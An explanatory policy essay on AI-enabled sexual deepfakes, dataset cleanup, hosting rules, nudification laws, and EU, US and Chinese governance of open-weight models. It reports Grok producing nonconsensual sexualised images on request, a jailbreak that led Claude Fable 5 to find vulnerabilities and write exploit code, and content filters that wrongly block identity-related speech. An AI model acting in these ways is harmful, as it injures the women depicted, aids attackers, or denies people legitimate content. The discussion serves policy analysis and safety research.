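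People use LoRAs for harmless purposes, such as imitating a style of drawing, but they can also train one on photographs of a particular person to depict that person. According to tutorials and model descriptions reviewed in *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), this can take as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

A LoRA is a small file that people can share separately from the model it alters. The developer of the base model can keep sexual images out of the training data, but users can use a LoRA to restore the ability to make them. They can also combine a general photo-editing tool with a LoRA of someone's face, even if neither was made for abuse. Limits on the base model can't do much alone, so people have also tried to limit training datasets and the sites that host LoRAs.

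### Counting the variants

Hawkins and colleagues studied Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, and Hugging Face. To estimate the total, they listed every model variant on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four fifths also had the tag "LoRA".

The researchers collected 15,349 variants of two leading open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from both sites, leaving out those that few people had downloaded. They judged by hand, from the names and descriptions, which variants were meant to depict a real person. About 2,080 were, and 96% of these depicted women. Civitai hosted roughly nine in ten of them.

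The people depicted weren't all famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" variants, 14 were of people who perform in pornography. None of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the subject's consent.

The study can't show how many sexual images people made, because a downloader might make thousands or none. The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had "nude", but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid such labels. The count also excludes LoRAs that people kept private. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image generators, though the figures come from public listings.

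The timing suggests that a better open model made the problem worse. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of the new Flux LoRAs the researchers examined on Civitai depicted real people.

### Cleaning LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on images linked in LAION-5B, a dataset published by the German non-profit LAION. LAION (2023) stressed that the dataset contains links and captions but no images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material among the dataset's more than 5.8 billion entries. 404 Media reported that outside bodies had confirmed 1,008 of them, and LAION took the dataset down.

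LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after comparing the dataset's links with lists from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.5 million, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. Anyone with an old copy can use the new one to find and delete the same entries.

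This made the data safer for future models but did not change existing ones. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That week the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old and lightly filtered version, from Hugging Face, and described this as routine retirement. Other people had copies, and a few months later Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than 3 million monthly downloads of that version on the same site.

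Stanford's researchers could find the illegal links because LAION-5B was public, which is a point in favour of publishing training data.

### New rules at Civitai and Hugging Face

When Hawkins and colleagues counted the variants, Civitai already prohibited suggestive depictions of real people. But it applied the rule only to the images on its pages, so a variant could stay if its sample images weren't suggestive. Hugging Face had stricter rules, which prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, yet it hosted almost 200 of the variants. Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of children much better. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built for child abuse imagery, and the researchers found no variants on the site designed to depict real-looking children.

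Card payment processors then pressured Civitai. It first stopped people from earning money from likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. But money can't have been the main motive for most uploaders, because tips for all 34,439 "Celebrity" variants totaled only about $1,500. In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people, citing the payment companies and new laws (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

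Users had a short time to save the models before Civitai deleted them. They uploaded copies to Hugging Face, and somebody built an archive linking each deleted model to its copies. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had traced the collection. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, found that 99.6% of the models shared there had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. About 63% of the models had disappeared from the original site at least once but were still available elsewhere. The study concludes that sites should focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

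The ban may still have helped. It removed the easiest way to find such models, and a casual user may not look for an archive. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that people on 4chan shared more of these tools about two months after the ban. This suggests that some users moved there, but the increase was brief. Nobody has measured whether the number of abusive images fell.

A ban on hosting also does little to protect someone whose harasser trains a LoRA at home. Mai and colleagues cite research on 4chan in which 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of that difference may come from where the researchers looked, but it is consistent with the fact that 20 photographs are enough to train a LoRA of someone.

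Checking uploaded LoRAs is difficult because the obvious test is to run the model, which could create an illegal image. An alternative is to feed random noise through the model with the LoRA attached and classify the activations, without producing a picture. Mai and colleagues report that this method can identify LoRAs specialised for child abuse imagery. It can't yet identify whether a LoRA makes intimate images of a particular woman, so a host that receives her complaint may have to rely on the file's name and description.

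### Laws against tools made for abuse

Earlier laws mostly dealt with people who shared the images. Several laws of 2025 and 2026 also cover the tools.

| Law | Tools it covers |
|---|---|
| England and Wales: Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Generators made with the intention of producing child abuse imagery or intimate images without consent |
| Texas: Responsible AI Governance Act 2025 | AI systems whose sole intended purpose is to produce such images |
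| Minnesota: HF 1606 | Services that let users "nudify" an identifiable person, unless the user must apply substantial skill |
| EU: AI Act, as amended in 2026 | AI systems made for this purpose, and those that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards |
| US federal: TAKE IT DOWN Act 2025 | None, but sharing the images is a crime and platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |

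Laws based on intent don't restrict general-purpose models, but they are hard to apply to a model file found on a laptop without prompts or pictures. As of November 2026, Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecutions under such laws in England and Wales or the United States. Minnesota's law applies based on what a service does rather than on intent, but its exception for skilled users might cover someone who trains a LoRA.

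The EU's ban goes furthest because it can apply to a developer who never intended the images to be made. It has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers who lack adequate safeguards are responsible for output that is foreseeable and reproducible "without significant technical modification". It is unclear whether 15 minutes of LoRA training is a significant modification. If it is, the developer of an open base model is probably not responsible for the output. Otherwise, the developer needs safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and nobody has reliable ones. An open-source licence doesn't exempt the developer, since the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't extend the Act's open-source exemption to prohibited practices.

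Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the day the EU ban on AI nudification took effect, though one day is too soon to judge the law. The ten sites had over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. These companies may be easier to influence than the sites because they have offices in Europe and control the channels through which many users find the apps.

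### Grok, a hosted model

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent this abuse. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress the women or change their clothes. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined about 50,000 conversations in which Grok made images and found that around 3% produced a sexualised image of someone without their consent. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women or girls. Abusers didn't need a LoRA, a graphics card or technical knowledge, and the photographs were already on X.

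Unlike the developer of Stable Diffusion, X could change Grok for everyone. In January it limited image generation on the site to paying users, then said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Outsiders also knew whom to hold responsible. The European Commission and three British and Irish regulators opened formal investigations into such images, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News headline that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

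A host can do all this but may choose not to, so hosted access protects people only when the host enforces limits or somebody can make it do so. The Grok study found sexualised images throughout the period it covered. Mai and colleagues describe a test of 155 face-swapping services in which 70% complied with requests for nude images.

The requests to Grok also show why a limit is hard to define. About 60% asked for more revealing clothes, 42% asked for clothes to be removed or for more nudity, and some asked for both. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the EU ban as covering images of "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities", so the ban may not cover a picture that puts a colleague in a bikini. A filter strict enough to stop that picture could also block a swimwear shop's advertisements.

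### When filters silence the people they should protect

The best-known example of a filter misfiring comes from C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. To build it, Google's researchers deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that pages mentioning sexual orientations such as "gay" or "lesbian" were among the most likely to be deleted, though many were neither sexual nor offensive. The filter removed 42% of the text in African American English and 32% of the text in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of the text in white American English. Fewer than a third of the deleted pages belonged to groups of mostly sexual material.

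The list failed because it ignored context. The same word can appear in pornography, in advice for gay teenagers or in a conversation between friends. A model trained on the remaining text would have fewer examples of how these groups write about themselves.

Newer filters use trained classifiers or language models instead of lists, but they make similar mistakes. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tested several moderation services and found that they wrongly flagged speech about identity groups more often than other speech. For example, they tended to mistake writing about disability for self-harm. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn et al., 2024) tested five language models on posts containing slurs that gender-queer people have reclaimed. The models did worst when the author belonged to the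 group the slur targets, scoring at most 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

These studies don't show how often image filters make mistakes, but the EU's fines give companies a strong incentive to block too much. A company risks a fine of 7% of its turnover if it lets through an illegal image, but only a complaint if it wrongly refuses a breast-cancer charity. Paul, Weiss lists classifiers and the filtering of training data among the safeguards that the law's preamble discusses.

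A rule about consent is narrower than a rule about sexual content. The EU ban applies to identifiable people who haven't explicitly agreed, so an adult performer can still license her own likeness. No classifier can tell from a picture whether she agreed, but a hosting site can ask for evidence. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require this evidence before they accept a model of a real person. This would burden honest uploaders, but less than Civitai's ban, which doesn't appear to exempt people who want to share a model of themselves.

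### Who had a say

Some of the people who made the EU's law had been targets themselves. The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of its members, mostly women (The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps*, 2026). The Parliament's Green group counts 147 targeted politicians across Europe, 138 of them women (Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*). They understood the harm and, unlike a schoolgirl who is targeted, could change the law. The Commission is inviting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect.

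LAION worked with child-protection organisations instead of the victims themselves, which was reasonable because the victims are children and nobody should ask them to look at the material again. Payment companies, whose main concern is their own legal and commercial risk, put the decisive pressure on Civitai. They also got the site to ban several kinds of fetish content that need not depict a real person.

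The groups most exposed to over-blocking have had less influence. Adult performers are frequent targets of these models and may also lose lawful work when a site bans sexual content broadly. Gay and transgender people are harassed with such images, and filters also remove their writing. A company could ask both groups to try a filter before launching it, then publish how often it wrongly blocks each group's material. Victims also need a way to get a model removed without describing the abuse again to every site that hosts a copy, which Mai and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

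## When governments set the conditions

The EU's ban on nudification tools applies to what an AI system does, whether or not its weights are public. Governments can also set conditions on a model's release. The EU exempts many open models from part of its general rules. The United States decided in 2024 to monitor open models before restricting them, but in June 2026 it suddenly required a licence for two closed models. China encourages open releases and is discussing limits on the most capable models.

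### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and applies to any developer that offers one in the EU. The developer must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

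Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative. They must still have the copyright policy and the training summary, because published weights don't show what data a model was trained on.

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 accept licences that require credit or require copies to carry the same terms, but not licences that allow only research or exclude companies above a certain size. The MIT licence therefore qualifies, but Llama 4 and Kimi K3 seem not to, because Llama 4's licence has a limit of 700 million users and Kimi K3's has a revenue limit. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions that prevent serious harm, so a licence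 like BLOOM's isn't automatically excluded, though its ban on medical advice looks broad.

The developer also can't charge for the model, even indirectly. It loses the exemption if users have to buy technical support to get the model, or can reach it only through a site that charges them or shows them advertising. It may sell optional services alongside a free download, and many open-weight developers earn money this way. The Act requires less than the Open Source Initiative's definition, since a developer can keep its training code private and still qualify for the exemption.

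A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption however open it is. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold, although it beat Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

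Training compute is a rough guide to danger, so the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its abilities or its number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that it poses no such risk.

Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. *Beyond the Binary* adds that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on the model.

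The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

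An order to withdraw an open-weight model can't remove the copies people already have, so the Commission's powers are most useful before publication. The Act helps a little by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will, which can happen while the model is still in training.

The exemption itself does little to influence whether anyone publishes a model. It saves a small developer some paperwork, and the models that worry people most are the least likely to qualify for it.

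### Monitoring before restricting

In July 2024 NTIA, the US government's advisory agency on telecommunications and information policy, reported on powerful models with widely available weights. President Biden had requested the report in a 2023 executive order. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against thresholds set for each kind of risk, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to weights.

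Monitoring may detect a danger only after the weights are out. It makes more sense if dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, as they usually have, because a government that tests each new closed model then learns what open-weight models will probably be able to do some months later. The warning from Claude Mythos Preview came 129 days before GLM-5.3. But a warning is useful only if the government has decided what finding would make it act and has some power over the next developer to publish weights.

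Since then, the US government has kept the monitoring but has not settled the thresholds. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which had also set reporting requirements for developers. That month, the outgoing administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the Diffusion Rule). It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 then encouraged American companies to publish open models and assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks.

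On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary 30-day window in which the government can examine "covered frontier models" before release. Classified tests will determine which models the order covers, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. California Insider quotes the order as stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

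The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), outsiders still didn't know by mid-October which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

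Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on cooperation from developers, not from laboratories in adversarial countries. That explains why the framework can't control Chinese models, but not why an American company that publishes its model's weights should get less scrutiny than one that keeps an equally capable model closed.

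CAISI has meanwhile collected much of the evidence NTIA wanted, including its September assessment of GLM-5.3. No restriction on open weights followed. It's hard to say whether that was the right decision under NTIA's plan, because the government never published the level of risk that would justify a restriction.

### Eighteen days in June

The first US licence requirement for access to particular AI models came ten days after the June order. It applied to closed models, which the government could shut off.

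On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

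According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence on Saturday 13 June and advertised it as a model without borders that any business could run on its own hardware. Z.ai can't have built the model in response to the order, but the order was good publicity for it. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen.

**Tuesday 16 June.** Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter, which the government had not made public.

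**Tuesday 23 June.** Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

On **Friday 26 June**, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to the model, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another developer announced the same day that it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

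On Tuesday 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick said the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it, Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. The word "approve" seems inconsistent with the government's position four weeks earlier, when it ruled out preclearance.

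The order affected automated use of the models as well as direct use through a chatbot. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for every internal tool that might call one of the models automatically. An American firm could break the rules if its coding software sent a Canadian employee's request to Fable 5, even if the employee didn't know which model was answering.

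### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

The letter cited national security but gave no details. The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The fear was that foreign users could get Mythos 5's hacking ability through the public model.

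Anthropic replied that the jailbreak didn't reach that ability. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

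If the tests are right, this is a strong argument about marginal risk, because foreign users could already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in the result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them, and the government has published nothing that contradicts them. The comparison can't show whether a variation on the technique might have unlocked something worse. Anthropic said thousands of hours of testing before release had found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, though it expected someone to find one eventually.

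Anthropic also objected to the standard. Every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so a government that recalled a model for each one would stop nearly all new releases. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company proposed grading jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack they help with;
- how much effort it takes to turn them into a real attack;
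- how easily others can find them.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first. With such a scale, Commerce and Anthropic could at least have debated something specific.

To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power. The company says CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

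The order led to a fix for behaviour that Anthropic considers harmless and to closer government testing, which may matter more. It also left users worldwide without Fable 5 for over two weeks, and the defenders in Glasswing without Mythos 5 for two. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), in the magazine *Foreign Policy In Focus*, argues that the reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. That is plausible for Fable 5 but less convincing for Mythos 5, which had no equal on the open market that June.

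Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but only through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Without such a process, officials could use the power for other purposes. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls can keep AI laboratories in line, and he ruled out Anthropic's return as a Pentagon supplier (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A company that depends on a government for both contracts and permission to operate may settle a dispute with that government even if it could have won.

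### Whether hosted access is an export

US export law lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. It also treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If an engineer in Seattle shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, this may count as a "deemed export" to Canada.

The dispute is over whether a foreigner who sends a question to Fable 5 and gets an answer has received an export. The weights stay on computers in the United States, and the user sees only the answer.

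Commerce relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about such use. But it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, since the letter also covered people with no apparent link to military intelligence, such as a nurse in Norway.

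The case against the order rests largely on Commerce's earlier statements. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

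The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with enough access may be able to acquire much of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the compiled program a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat showing the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make that a deemed export, it is hard to see why it would make access to a chatbot one.

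The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that particular answers could count as controlled technology. If a model explained how to build a controlled missile part, the explanation might need a licence, as an engineer's would. This theory avoids the question of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and didn't say which controlled items the answers would help anyone make.

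The critics have the better argument under the existing rules, though Commerce could change them or Congress could pass the bill. The department lifted the order a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which made a court ruling much less urgent.

### Why export law works poorly on published weights

Export rules can restrict sharing weights privately more than publishing them. A company that gives a foreign laboratory a private copy of its weights has clearly transferred technology, and this would probably count as a release, according to *Harvard Law Review*. But export rules generally don't apply to material that is already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the Diffusion Rule followed this principle by excluding "published" weights. Under that rule, an American company would have needed a licence to send the weights of its best model to many foreign partners, but not to post them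 publicly on Hugging Face.

A licence for a private transfer lets officials check the recipient, but once anyone can download a file, there is no recipient to check. This explains the exclusion for published weights, which otherwise looks absurd. Tech Policy Press gives the same practical reason, that nobody can contain weights worldwide after publication.

The government can therefore easily shut off hosted models, but its legal authority to do so is doubtful, and it has little practical control over published models. Sanctions don't clearly solve these problems, because the main sanctions law protects the exchange of "informational materials", which could arguably include model weights.

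Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The most direct chokepoint would be just before an American developer publishes a model. If a government could require a licence then, it could examine the model while the developer still had the only copies.

Such a licence would raise a constitutional problem, because US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still treat a restriction on open release as a form of prior restraint, the legal term for stopping a publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear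 whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required three safeguards that the June order lacked: a quick decision, prompt access to a court, and a burden of proof on the censor.

A requirement to get a licence before publication also wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai. The US government influences foreign developers mainly by controlling access to chips. The chip rules of November 2026 also require a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This could slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it does much less about models already released. At one byte per parameter, an attacker would need about 35 H100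 processors to load Kimi K3. That is expensive for one person but a tiny order for a data centre, and a smaller model needs fewer.

Governments could also restrict access through the sites that distribute weights. The US government could order Hugging Face to remove a model, but Civitai's experience suggests that copies would soon appear elsewhere. The journalist Tony Peng also objects that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. In reply, an article in Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews are ineffective if a model that fails can still be published, so governments must find some way to limit access to dangerous open-weight models. That problem is real, but removing a file from one website only partly solves it. Just Security proposes deciding how to release each model according to its risks, instead of trying to keep public information from particular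 countries. This requires someone to act before release, so it also depends on the country where the developer works.

### China's support for open releases

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so Beijing's policy affects their spread more than anything Washington can do. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi turned next to security and "controllability". Chinese regulations on generative AI likewise commit the state to giving development and security equal weight. Some observers took Xi's speech as a decision to support open weights whatever the risk, but Webster concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance development and security.

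Open releases help China in several ways. DeepSeek's founder told investors that the country has only 5% of America's computing power. Chinese companies can't easily serve the whole world from their own data centres, but they can publish the weights and let others run and improve the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption improves the models, which then leads to wider adoption. Having the weights also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their processors to the models. And developing countries that build on Chinese models may come to accept Chinese technical standards, which one Chinese law professor calls "using technology to carry rules".

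The national independence argument applies to China too, since a ministry or an army can run a downloaded model offline on secret data. Distrust abroad gives the companies another reason to release their models openly. A manager at Zhipu (Z.ai) told an interviewer that Americans "just don't accept your API", so the company had to be open to enter their market.

China's binding rules for generative AI mostly concern services. They apply to both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* found that they focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on unexpected abilities. China therefore controls a chatbot that a company runs in the country more strictly than what foreigners do with the company's published weights.

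That may change. At a meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to register it. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and fall under export controls. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, such as those that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

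Officials have started to discuss limits with the companies. Cheung and Wang write that the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and that officials raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a crime against national security. As of July, however, officials had decided nothing and published no regulation, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that leaders of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

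Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would push Beijing towards restriction, because anyone who used a model to organise protests would still have to reach people through closely watched Chinese platforms. He thinks a cyberattack on China, or one abroad that people blamed on a Chinese model, is more likely to do so. A demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen is also more likely to lead to restriction, although officials might require filtered training data or better safeguards instead of a ban. They may also feel that they have time, because the Americans will probably run into new dangers first if their models are about six months ahead.

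When Webster's article appeared in August, people were asking what Beijing would do once a Chinese model was as capable as Mythos. About two weeks later, the government let Z.ai publish GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. This supports Webster's view that a high score alone won't change the policy, and that it would take an attack or another event officials see as a threat to China.

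An engineer at Zhipu defended the current policy to Cheung and Wang by arguing that few people have the computers to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and that the US government, which does, already has better models. The argument is reasonable for rival states but weaker for criminals, who can rent processors. It also comes from a company whose business depends on publishing its models.

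Companies might also close their models without a government order. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, probably to sell cloud services, then went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Access to free Chinese models therefore depends on companies' commercial decisions as well as on the Chinese government.

### Evidence, appeal and foreign developers

The rules differ most in what a government has to show before it acts and what a developer can do about it.

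| | Evidence required | How a developer can object | Effect on foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU exemption and systemic-risk rules | The developer must meet the conditions for openness; training compute creates a presumption of systemic risk | It can contest the presumption, answer the Commission before a fine, and go to the EU's courts | The same duties apply to everyone who offers a model in the EU |
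| NTIA's monitoring | None from the developer; the government must gather evidence before restricting anything | Nothing to appeal until the government acts | None at first |
| US order of June 2026 | The letter cited a national security concern without details | It can apply for a licence, negotiate, or sue on limited grounds | None directly, but their American rival's customers may switch to them |
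| Chen Bing's proposal for China | A security assessment for frontier models | Cheung and Wang describe no appeal | Foreign companies could lose downloads they build on |

The right to sue over the June order was narrow because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A plaintiff has to make a broader claim, such as Legion LegalTech's argument that the department exceeded its powers. It generally can't win just by showing that the technical evidence was poor, which was Anthropic's main complaint.

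The best excuse for a weak procedure is the need to act quickly. If a public model really had been giving users working attacks on power grids, a government could not have waited months for a hearing. But emergency powers can have time limits. Commerce could have suspended the models for a few days, shown Anthropic the evidence, and then had to justify any extension to a judge. This adds little risk with a hosted model, because the government can shut it off again if its concerns prove correct. If the weights are to be released, the same procedure has to take place before publication.

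The EU's process is fairer but slower, and its reach over foreign developers is less certain than the Act's text suggests. Mistral and Google have offices, staff and customers in Europe, so they have reason to pay a fine. A Chinese laboratory with no European business could ignore one, and Europeans could still download its model. The Commission would then have more influence over companies that host the model in Europe or sell products built on it, if those companies count as providers under the Act. They usually become providers only after modifying the model substantially, so a company that runs the original weights may owe few of the duties that the laboratory ignored.
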